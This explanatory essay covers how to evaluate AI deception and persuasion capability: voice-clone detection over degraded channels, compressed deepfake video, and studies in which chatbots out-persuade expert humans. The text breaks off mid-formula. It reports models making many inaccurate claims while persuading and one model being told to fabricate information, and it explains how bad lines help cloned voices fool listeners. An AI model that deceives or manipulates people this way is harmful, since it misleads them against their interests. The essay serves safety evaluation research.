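# Measuring AI deception under the conditions in which people are really deceived

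## What a deception test measures and why the target's situation matters

Researchers test whether AI systems can deceive people by running experiments in which a participant hears a voice that may be a clone, or talks with a chatbot instructed to change her mind. They record what she comes to believe or do, and AI developers and public institutes use such results to judge how dangerous a model is. The conditions are usually easy for the participant. In a standard voice-clone study, she wears headphones, knows that some of the voices are fake, and has nothing to do except listen for them. An accounts clerk who gets a call from someone with the finance director's voice is in a harder position. The line is bad, the payment run closes in twenty minutes, and nobody has told him that the voice might be synthetic. Evaluators who want to know whether people in the clerk's position would be deceived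 mostly have data from experiments with easier conditions.

### Deception, persuasion and manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Philosophers call "deceive" a success verb because a lie that nobody believes deceives no one. Deception doesn't require a false statement. People can also mislead on purpose with a true remark, a put-on accent, or a police uniform when they are not police officers. Voice cloning is similar to the put-on accent, since a caller with a cloned voice may say only true things about an invoice and still deceive the clerk about who is calling.

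The traditional definition of deception requires an intention, but a test does not need to settle whether an AI model can have one. Deception capability can instead mean how often a system can get a person to believe something false, or to act on a false belief, when someone uses it for that purpose. The person it is used on is the target.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats deception as a type of manipulation and manipulation as a type of persuasion. Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the target's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with accurate evidence is persuading her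 without manipulating her. If it exploits her guilt instead, it is manipulating her, though it may not say anything false.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen treats deception and persuasion as separate capabilities that often occur together, rather than one as part of the other. She defines deception as a model's capability to "deliberately and strategically misinform a user". An evaluator could read that definition as allowing them to count a model's lies without checking whether anyone believed them. But Gausen wants randomised trials with human participants, because the same argument persuades some people and not others.

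Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, how far it changes beliefs or actions. Propensity can rise without a matching rise in efficacy. In their public-policy experiments, explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of responses with manipulative cues from 8.8% to 30.3%. An evaluator who read only the transcripts would have expected this to affect participants, but it made no significant difference to what they went on to believe or do.

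They call manipulation "dyadic", meaning that it takes a manipulator and a person whose view actually changes. For voices and video, the channel that carries the message also matters, including its bandwidth, noise, delay and compression. Their own experiments used text, where the channel hardly varies. A cloned voice that fails to deceive over studio monitors may succeed over a mobile phone. Success depends on the message, the channel and the target together, so a test that fixes the channel and the target at one convenient setting measures the system only at that setting.

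### What the evaluation is for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, and its results inform decisions about release and safeguards. These tests now cover manipulation. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for manipulation that the company labels exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that could reasonably result in additional severe harm.

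An evaluation of this sort may answer either of two questions, and people often run them together.

A deception test can measure what a model can achieve at its best. Google runs "early warning evaluations" for this purpose, and tries to give the model suitable scaffolding (software that lets it plan and use tools), extra computing power and other augmentations to approximate the systems that others will build with it. This approach is sound because an evaluator who tests a model half-heartedly will miss what a determined attacker would find.

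The other question is how much harm to expect. Once a model reaches a threshold, Google assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. It can consider how likely misuse is, how widely it will deploy the model and how often similar incidents have happened.

The two questions call for different targets. The augmentations Google names all apply to the model, but an attacker also has some choice over the victim's situation. He can call in the last half hour before the deadline, and he can use a bad line and apologise for it. A test of the best achievable result therefore has reason to include a hurried clerk and a poor connection. A test of expected harm needs the ordinary mix of calls, including the many that the clerk never answers. One experimental set-up probably cannot serve both purposes, and a score is easy to misuse if the report does not state which of the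 two was tested.

### The argument for realistic conditions

The argument is that people catch fakes by paying attention to a clear signal, that laboratories supply both, and that laboratory scores therefore misstate what a system could do elsewhere. Some of these steps are better supported than others.

Detection plausibly depends on attention and signal quality, judging by the cues listeners say they use. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, collected the cues that participants reported across earlier studies, including background noise, reverb, odd intonation, mispronounced words, breathing and the placing of pauses. Many of these are small and brief. A phone line that strips out part of the sound could remove some of them, and a listener who is typing could miss others. But a noisy line could also make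 a genuine caller sound wrong, and distraction may matter less than expected. In Gohsen and colleagues' own experiment, a light second task made no significant difference to accuracy. Tests should therefore measure the effects of attention and signal quality in each condition.

It is well documented that laboratory studies get participants to pay attention. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) gave listeners unlimited time, let them replay each clip freely and required them to hear it through before answering. They also checked at random that participants remembered their instructions. Of the 152 people who attempted the study, 50 made submissions that passed validation. These precautions are sensible for learning what careful listeners can hear, but they also screen out inattentive people, whom a fraudster would want to reach.

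Deception tests are less consistent in giving participants a clean signal than in having their full attention. Of the twelve earlier studies of voice-clone detection that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, eight were online surveys, in which researchers have little control over whether participants use headphones or cheap speakers, or whether a television is on. The picture of a participant listening through headphones is therefore partly idealised. Still, most of these studies did not deliberately degrade the audio by a known amount, and uncontrolled noise in participants' homes is no substitute because nobody knows how much of it there was.

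Laboratory fidelity here means testing with clean signals and attentive, informed targets, so that only the quality of the fake or the argument is measured. Clean conditions are easy to reproduce and let evaluators compare this year's model with last year's, and there is no single "realistic" condition to replace them. Akbulut and colleagues accept that any controlled study of this kind involves a trade-off in validity. The case for clean conditions is stronger for ranking models than for setting thresholds, because a release decision depends on how often the system succeeds as well as whether it beats its predecessor. Even a ranking might not carry over if a phone line blurred the difference between an excellent voice clone and a mediocre one.

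Researchers disagree about whether testing under different conditions overstates or understates capability. For detection, the usual claim is that laboratory tests overstate people's ability. Erscoi and Kinnunen say that existing benchmarks produce "a systematic overestimate of human detection capability". Gohsen and colleagues argue more cautiously that studies whose participants do nothing but detect may give an incomplete picture. Neither paper's own experiment shows the overestimate. Erscoi and Kinnunen found that the trust cues they varied had no main effect on detection, and they suspect that the task itself had already made everyone suspicious. That explanation is reasonable, but their claim that benchmarks overestimate detection still needs to be demonstrated.

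Persuasion researchers have made a parallel argument that reaches the opposite conclusion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) start from an old two-step account of political persuasion, in which voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Campaigns spend heavily to get their messages received, whereas experiments pay people to read or chat, so research that measures only acceptance may greatly overestimate the threat. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) draw the same conclusion from a field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use moved them by 0.034. They also explain why surveys might underestimate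 persuasion. A survey participant meets an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas a real user may have trusted theirs for months and can hear the same argument repeatedly.

These two literatures are compatible because attention affects the two kinds of deception differently. Attentive listeners are more likely to notice the flaws in a cloned voice, but a chatbot's long argument can persuade only people who pay enough attention to follow it. The clerk's phone call involves both effects. Because he is in a hurry, he may not notice that the breathing is wrong, but he may also say that he'll ring back tomorrow. The argument for realism doesn't establish which effect is larger, for hurry or for any other condition, so we shouldn't assume that more realistic conditions always make people easier to deceive.

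Evaluators should therefore vary features of the target's situation. A realism parameter is a feature that an evaluator can set, such as the quality of the line, the workload or the time allowed. Running the same fakes at two line qualities shows how much line quality changes the result and in which direction. If an evaluator instead makes the whole test "more lifelike" at once, the result changes but the evaluator can't tell why.

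### Sensitivity and criterion

The percentage of correct answers is an inadequate measure for comparisons of this sort because it combines how well a person tells genuine from fake with how readily the person says "genuine" when in doubt. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. In its model, every voice gives the listener some impression of genuineness. Genuine voices give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the listener judges a voice genuine if its impression is above a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between them.

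Let H be the share of genuine items that a person accepts as genuine, and F the share of fakes that the person accepts. F is the acceptance rate, which is the figure an attacker cares about. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion to standard-deviation units on the normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.841) is 1 and z(0.159) is −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two apart at all. A c of 0 means no lean either way, a negative c a lean towards accepting and a positive c a lean towards suspicion. (If someone accepts every item or none, z is infinite, and researchers have to adjust the proportions slightly before they can compute anything.)

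Suppose, with invented figures, that a clerk hears equal numbers of genuine and cloned callers in three situations.

| Situation | H | F | Percent correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet office, clear line | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Clear line, caller has the boss's voice | 97.7% | 50.0% | 74% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Quiet office, bad line | 73.9% | 26.1% | 74% | 1.3 | 0 |

In the second row z(H) is 2 and z(F) is 0, which gives d′ = 2 and c = −1. The boss's voice and the bad line each lower percent correct by ten points, but for different reasons. With the boss's voice, the clerk hears the difference between genuine and fake as well as ever but is far readier to say yes, and half the fakes get through. On the bad line, he is as ready to say yes as before but worse at hearing the difference, and about a quarter get through. A rule that he must ring back before paying anyone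 could deal with the first problem. Telling him to be more suspicious on the bad line would make him turn away more genuine callers, because he is less able to tell which ones to suspect.

Percent correct also shifts with the base rate, the share of messages that are deceptive. If one caller in a hundred is a clone, the clerk who lets half the clones through is right 97% of the time, while the clerk on the bad line is still right only 74%, so the more dangerous situation gets a much better score.

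Real data show the same problem. Erscoi and Kinnunen asked listeners to mark the parts of each clip that sounded fake, and scored the responses for each fifth of a second. Accuracy was 96.4% on fully genuine clips and 8.3% on fully synthetic ones. A listener who marked nothing would have scored 100% and 0%, so both figures could reflect the same tendency to leave clips unmarked. Erscoi and Kinnunen report low sensitivity (a d′ of 0.43), with wide variation between people. Across all clips, listeners left 92.9% of the genuine stretches and 80.6% of the synthetic ones unmarked. Those pooled shares put c at about −1.2, a strong lean towards acceptance, and d′ nearer 0.6. Some of that lean must come from the task, because doing nothing counts as "genuine".

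Accuracy figures from different studies are even harder to compare. Many of the figures Gohsen and colleagues reviewed fall between 60% and 80%, but the lowest, 16%, comes from an experiment on partly faked clips in which listeners chose among three answers instead of two.

Persuasion experiments have no genuine items to accept, so d′ and c don't apply to them. They measure how far beliefs moved compared with a control group, often in standard deviations of participants' opinions. Velez and colleagues measured a shift of 0.36 standard deviations, equal to about 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the policy question. That figure can't be compared with a d′ of 0.43, even though both are in standard deviations.

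## Poor phone lines, background noise and compressed video

The bad phone line is the easiest to reproduce of all the conditions that make the accounts clerk's position harder than a laboratory participant's. An evaluator can pass the same recordings through a simulated phone network, or add restaurant noise, and change nothing else about the test. Few researchers have done this with human listeners, though. The most thorough experiment on speech dates from 2021, when many synthetic voices still had flaws that people could hear on a clear line, so its results may not fully apply to the voices of 2026.

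### What a channel takes out of a signal

An ordinary narrowband phone call carries no sound above 4 kHz, which removes much of the hiss in an "s" and the airy part of a breath. Mobile networks remove more. For every 20 milliseconds of speech, the AMR codec (coder and decoder) used in GSM networks sends the settings of a filter that imitates the speaker's vocal tract, plus a code for the pulses and noise that drive the filter. The receiving phone rebuilds the speech from these rather than from the original sound wave. At its lowest rate, 4.75 kilobits a second, the codec uses 95 bits for each 20 milliseconds, compared with 5,120 for a clean 16 kHz recording at 16 bits a sample. On a poor mobile connection, the listener therefore hears partly synthetic speech even when the caller is a real person.

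Internet calls add packet loss. The network carries speech in small packets, some of which arrive late or never, and the software covers each gap by repeating or fading the sound just before it. Background noise masks quiet sounds that happen at the same time, although it removes nothing from the signal.

A phone or video channel can remove or mask many of the small cues that listeners rely on. It can also distort both genuine and cloned voices, so a metallic sound no longer helps listeners tell them apart.

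The best-documented evidence of what compression removes from speech comes from software detectors. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) screened 36 acoustic features for differences between genuine and fake speech. Only four differed widely, and all four described the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, which lies well inside the telephone band. A classifier using all 36 features had an equal error rate of 9.5%, meaning that at one setting it accepted 9.5% of fakes and rejected 9.5% of genuine speech. That rate rose to 23.5% when the codecs changed. A classifier using only the four formant features went from 17.0% to 22.9%, so the other 32 features gave no advantage after the change.

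Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, found that three detectors performed markedly worse when codecs were combined with packet loss. Neural codecs such as Google's Lyra use a trained network to rebuild speech sent over very low-bandwidth connections. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that they degrade detection more than conventional codecs do.

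*Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that most detectors coped well with added noise, but that compression impaired them even when the audio still sounded good. It suggests that this is because detectors rely on traces too subtle for human ears. Losing those traces wouldn't affect the clerk, who couldn't hear them anyway, so measuring the effect on people requires listening tests.

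### A listening test over four channels

Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021), in *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, ran the test most relevant to the clerk. They used genuine recordings and the output of three text-to-speech systems from ASVspoof 2019, a public challenge for software that detects fake voices. Earlier listeners had ranked A10 highest for quality, followed by A07 and then A08. A10 used Google's Tacotron 2 with an added component for imitating a particular speaker. A08 suits an attacker who wants to generate speech fast.

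Each voice went through four channels:

- clean audio, with no degradation
- a simulated GSM call at the lowest AMR rate
- a recording of a crowded restaurant, mixed in at a level meant to resemble a real conversation there
- a Zoom call on which the researchers set an 85% chance of dropping each incoming frame, and from which they picked passages with obvious damage

Listeners imagined they were responsible for catching fake voices at a bank. They rated 32 clips, two for each combination of voice and channel, from 1 (definitely synthesised) to 7 (definitely human). They knew that some clips were fake and which channel each clip came through, and they could replay each one as often as they liked. The researchers analysed ratings from 165 of the 179 people who finished. They reduced the ratings to "human" or "not human" and dropped the 161 answers at the midpoint.

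Overall, listeners were right 56% of the time. That figure is hard to use because three quarters of the clips were fake, so a listener who answered "synthesised" every time would have scored 75%.

In clean audio, listeners took the two weaker systems for human about 20% of the time, and both A10 and genuine speech about 80%. In restaurant noise, the rates rose to around 45% for the weaker systems, 88% for A10 and around 90% for genuine speech. On the mobile line, listeners took the weaker systems for human about as often as in the restaurant, but they accepted A10 more often than genuine speech and disagreed widely about the genuine recordings.

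The internet call had the opposite effect, making every kind of voice sound less human, including genuine speech. The median rating for each kind fell below 50% human. Terblanche and colleagues suggest that listeners who expect fakes take dropped frames as a sign of a fake. That is plausible for such a poor connection, but the experiment did not test it.

Listeners in every age group gave the most correct answers on the internet call, even though that connection did the most to make genuine callers sound fake. Their high score is misleading because there were three fakes for every genuine clip, so any channel that makes people more likely to answer "fake" raises the score.

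Some differences between listeners were significant. People who had grown up in the UK did better, probably because the voices had English and Scottish accents. Young adults did best on the internet call and worst on the mobile line, where people over 50 did best. Headphones helped with the two weaker systems, but listeners with loudspeakers were better at spotting A10, a result that Terblanche and colleagues could not explain.

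### Lost sensitivity or greater readiness to accept

Noise hiding flaws may explain part of the jump from 20% to 45% in restaurant noise, but listeners also accepted more genuine speech. If the noise had only hidden flaws, they would have become worse at recognising genuine speech. Calculating d′ and c separates the two effects, because d′ measures how well listeners tell genuine speech from fake and c measures their overall tendency to accept speech as genuine.

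In clean audio, the hit rate (H) is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate (F) is 0.20, so z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.84. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.68 and a criterion (c) of about 0. In restaurant noise, H is 0.90 and F is 0.45, so z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −0.13, which gives d′ ≈ 1.41 and c ≈ −0.58. Sensitivity fell a little, and the criterion moved a long way towards acceptance.

Holding one value at its clean level while varying the other shows the effect of each change alone. In general, F is the share of the normal curve below −d′/2 − c.

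| Case | Genuine accepted (H) | Weaker fakes accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Restaurant noise | 90% | 45% | 1.41 | −0.58 |
| Only sensitivity changes | 76% | 24% | 1.41 | 0 |
| Only the criterion changes | 92% | 40% | 1.68 | −0.58 |

Most of the extra deception in the restaurant occurred because listeners were more willing to call any voice human. That change in criterion alone would have raised acceptance of the weaker fakes by about twenty points, compared with about four for the loss of sensitivity alone.

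The inputs are approximate group figures, so the second decimal place means little. If the true figures under noise were 88% and 47%, d′ would be 1.25, and if they were 92% and 43%, it would be 1.58. The criterion would stay between −0.55 and −0.61. The shift in readiness is therefore much more certain than the exact loss of sensitivity, which might be quite small.

Signal detection theory can't explain why the criterion moved. Listeners knew when a clip came from a noisy restaurant and may have excused faults that they wouldn't have excused in a clean recording. Or the background may have made every voice seem more real, since people expect to hear humans in a restaurant. Both explanations predict the same H and F. A test that hid the channel from listeners or used plain white noise would distinguish them, and Terblanche and colleagues propose the white-noise comparison as future work.

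### When the channel makes genuine speech sound fake

Reviews often cite a German study from the same year as evidence that people are poor at detecting voice clones. Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, trained a Tacotron 2 model on about three hours of a professor's speech, then played eleven cloned clips and ten genuine ones to 102 people. Participants detected 37% of the fakes and judged 43% of all the clips correctly.

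The genuine clips were recorded with a professional microphone. To keep people from judging by sound quality, the researchers degraded the recordings with random combinations of noise, reverb, compression and changes to bass and treble. Some participants said afterwards that they had still judged by noise, reverb or a tinny sound because they could hear no difference in the way the voice spoke. The majority vote was wrong for most of the genuine clips and most of the fakes. The two percentages imply that participants accepted as genuine only about half of the genuine clips and about 63% of the clones, which gives a d′ slightly below zero.

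Even that is a rough estimate, because the researchers left out "no idea" answers (14% of the total) and gave half weight to "rather real" and "rather fake". The test also had no undegraded version, so the 37% doesn't measure how a poor line affects detection. Damage to the real recordings may account for much of it.

It also doesn't measure how well people know a familiar voice. Gohsen and colleagues describe the professor as familiar to the participants, but half of them were in a group where about two thirds did not know his voice. That group detected 27% of the fakes, compared with 63% for students who knew him in person and 55% for students who knew him from online lectures. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the differences, because his colleagues also detected only 27%. Barnekow and colleagues point to the students' motivation, younger ears and background in IT.

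*What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of deepfake video, offers a loose parallel where sound was lost through the viewer's hearing rather than the line. Hearing participants mistook an average of 1.7 of 15 genuine clips for fakes, compared with 4.0 for cochlear-implant users, 4.3 for hard-of-hearing participants and 5.0 for deaf participants. These groups differ from hearing viewers in more than the signal they receive, but the direction matches the internet call, where people with less information doubted real speech.

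If an evaluator degrades only the fakes or only the genuine recordings, the results will reflect the degradation as well as the voice. Both should pass through the same channel, and the report should state how often each was accepted as genuine.

### Compressed video

Video encoders save space by cutting each frame into blocks, rounding away fine detail within them and describing most frames as changes from their neighbours. Platforms repeat the process whenever someone reposts a clip. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, compared real and generated frames before and after 20 rounds of simulated reposting. Before reposting, the generated frame had faint, scattered traces over smooth areas such as sky and smoke. Afterwards those traces were gone, and both frames carried the encoder's block patterns. WaveRep, a detector that relies on such traces, ranked fakes above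 real videos 93% of the time before re-encoding but was close to guessing within five re-encodes.

People also become less accurate at spotting fakes when quality drops, and studies have tested them on the same kinds of fake at different qualities. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) showed 204 participants, mostly computer science students, still images from real and manipulated videos for two to six seconds each. Accuracy was 68.7% on uncompressed images, 66.6% with light compression, which the researchers call visually nearly lossless, and 58.7% with heavy compression. If viewers were not biased towards answering "real" or "fake", d′ fell from about 0.97 without compression to 0.44 with heavy compression. In the group's earlier *FaceForensics* (2018), 14 viewers were right about half the time on heavily compressed images, which is what guessing would give.

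NeuralTextures, one of the four manipulation methods, was an exception. It altered only the mouth region, and viewers detected it less often than chance. Detection improved only in the heavily compressed images, more likely because viewers called more of the poor images fake, whatever they showed, than because compression made the flaws easier to see. They would then have caught more fakes without being better at telling them from real images, though percent correct alone can't confirm this.

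Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, did report both error rates. They showed silent 12-second clips of faces to separate groups of about 180 people, one with ordinary video and one with heavy compression at the same setting of 40 that Rössler and colleagues had used. Acceptance of fakes rose from 27% to 35%, while acceptance of genuine videos fell from 72% to 60%. From those rates, d′ drops from about 1.2 to about 0.65, and the criterion barely moves. (The paper's appendix lists a sensitivity of 4.57 for compressed video. This must be a misprint, since the rates beside it rule it out.)

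Heavy video compression and restaurant noise both increased the number of successful fakes. Compression made people worse at telling real videos from fake ones, while the noise mostly made them more trusting.

Combining several viewers' judgments doesn't fully make up for compression either, because it corrects individual mistakes but can't restore detail that none of them saw. When Josephs and colleagues took the majority verdict on each clip, it was correct for 84% of the ordinary videos and 72% of the compressed ones.

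Random noise on a video link may hinder people more than machines in detecting deepfakes. In *Human vs. Automatic Detection of Deepfake Videos Over Noisy Channels* (Prasad, Hadar and colleagues, 2022), 192 people classified real and fake videos with and without transmission faults. The noise distracted them heavily, while neural networks classified the distorted videos perfectly, even when trained only on clean ones.

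People can sometimes detect deepfakes well even in poor video. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested 200 people on videos of everyday activities that volunteers had filmed with mobile phones. Participants were correct about 78% of the time, while software detectors were close to chance. A modest phone camera hinders viewers less than heavy compression does, and a person moving around a room may give them more to notice than a cropped face. The result is a good reason to treat different kinds of low quality as separate test conditions.

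Results for the newest clips are the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips from recent generators after simulated reposting. Accuracy was 54.7%, about what a viewer would get by calling every clip fake. Participants judged 67% of the real clips and 56% of the fakes to be real, for a d′ of about 0.3, and the specialists did no better than the students. Nobody judged the same clips before compression, so the generators may have been good enough to deceive these viewers without it.

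### What is left to hide when the fake is good

In Terblanche and colleagues' experiment, listeners accepted A10 about as often as genuine speech in clean audio. Because d′ was already close to zero, adding noise could do little to make A10 harder to detect.

The channel still changed how often A10 succeeded. Acceptance rose from about 80% to 88% in the restaurant and fell below half on the internet call. When a fake is indistinguishable from genuine speech, people accept both equally often over the same line, and both rates shift together with the listeners' criterion for accepting a voice as real. An evaluator could in principle predict how often a perfect clone would succeed on a given line by playing listeners only real recordings, provided the listeners expected the same mixture of real and fake voices.

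Current clones are close to this point in some tests but not in others. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players detected 61.3% of fakes from commercial services and accepted 64.1% of genuine clips, which gives a d′ of about 0.65. They could replay each clip, and they learned the right answer after every round. A bad line did not cause their difficulty, although some will have had poor loudspeakers.

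Other studies have found similar results. In a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues of commercial voice clones, described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026), participants correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 22 people short scam-call scripts in AI and human voices. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time. The researchers report a d′ near zero, but with equal numbers of AI and human clips, 37.5% implies a negative value, around −0.6 or lower. Participants may therefore have heard a difference but confused which voices were AI and which were human. The test used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result could be specific to those four.

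*Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) directly compares old and new voice-cloning systems. In clean recordings, 82 ordinary listeners had an F1 score of 0.92 on clones from YourTTS, a 2022 system, and 0.48 on clones that the commercial service ElevenLabs produced in 2024. F1 combines the share of fakes that listeners catch with the share of their "fake" judgements that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Two practising forensic voice examiners heard the same English recordings and detected 94% of the fully synthetic sentences from YourTTS and 65% of those from ElevenLabs.

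The examiners' results in Czech, the language of their casework, show how pooling listeners' answers can understate their ability. One examiner accepted all 16 genuine sentences but caught only 4 of 16 ElevenLabs sentences. The other caught all 16 but accepted only 5 genuine ones. Their pooled answers give a d′ of about 0.7, but calculated separately, with the usual adjustment for perfect scores, each examiner's d′ is about 1.3 or 1.4. Both could hear some difference, but one was much readier than the other to call a sentence genuine. Sixteen sentences per condition is very little data, but pooling has the same effect in any group whose members differ in how trusting they are. The pooled figures from Terblanche and colleagues and from Müller and Choong therefore probably understate what an individual listener can hear.

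A bad line can therefore still reduce some listeners' ability to detect AI voices, though by less than it could in 2021. Players in the listening game accepted the commercial voices 39% of the time. If a bad line removed all their remaining sensitivity without changing their criterion, acceptance would rise to about 51%. For the weaker systems of 2021, the same loss would have raised acceptance from 20% to 50%. A shift in criterion as large as the one in restaurant noise would raise acceptance of the commercial voices to about 61%, even with no loss of sensitivity.

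No later study appears to have repeated the 2021 experiment with present-day clones and human listeners to see whether current voices would produce that shift. Recent work on degraded speech has concentrated on software detectors. The experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Until someone runs it, an evaluator has better grounds for expecting a poor line to help weak clones than strong ones. That still matters for estimates of harm, because a bad connection may be all an attacker needs to make a fast, low-quality system convincing enough.

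## Message length and reply speed in conversation

A communication channel can limit how much someone can say. Text messages are short, a caller can say only so much in a minute, and most people type more slowly than they talk. These limits hardly affect a cloned voice that needs one sentence to deceive an accounts clerk. They matter more to a chatbot that persuades by supplying facts faster than a person could type them, which seems to be how current models do most of their persuading.

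### How the number of claims relates to persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change the minds of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the effects are in points on this scale, relative to a control group.

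The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinion by 8.3 points. A prompt to argue with facts and evidence moved it the most, by 10.6 points. Some better-known techniques did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's values.

The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across prompts, persuasion rose by 0.30 points with each additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had trained for conversation. This is strong evidence that claims persuade, but not quite proof, because the researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims.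 A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or organise its case better.

The models' claims were often inaccurate. With the evidence prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30.0%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate.

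The errors appear to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A persuasion score rises with the number of claims, true or false, so evaluators cannot use it to measure how much of a model's success came from misinforming people.

A model can also make more claims in a conversation than in a single message. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. Part of that gain may come from length rather than from the exchange itself. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between one-shot and interactive formats, but it had only eight one-shot results and four interactive ones.

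### AI against expert human persuaders

If AI's advantage comes from writing more, it should beat even skilled people wherever it can write at length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. Three experiments concerned ten UK policies. Participants chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

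To give the human side a fair chance, the researchers picked the best amateurs from 1,154 online workers through a four-round tournament. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and let these debaters choose the policies.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Pay and bonuses | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
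| 132 ordinary online workers | None | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of live practice | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | £30 an hour; about £10 per conversation; same prizes | 9.7 | 4.1 |
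| 19 professional canvassers | Policies sent 7 days ahead | £140 an hour; same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It showed how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching raised their effect by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's 4.6-point lead over the uncoached debaters uses its average across three experiments. In the debaters' own experiment it led by 6.0 points, which is the better figure to compare with 4.1. The researchers also estimated an effect for each person, and none exceeded the AI's average.

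The fourth experiment measured behaviour, specifically how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to donate. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more.

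This is good evidence that the advantage extends beyond survey answers, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy to agree to. The researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list several other limits. Their participants had volunteered for online surveys, and the persuaders were strangers to them. Experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people tested, and few people outside a paid study would sit through a 14-minute argument. The chat software also slowed the human persuaders, because nobody could paste in text and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. The researchers needed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner with a file of prepared answers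 could send much more, so some of the AI's lead may depend on the interface.

### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In the first experiment, elite debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI averaged 294 words in under a second. The second experiment therefore included an AI set to roughly match the debaters' message length and speed, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds.

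Delaying the replies was simple, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day so that its average over the whole study would approach the debaters':

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

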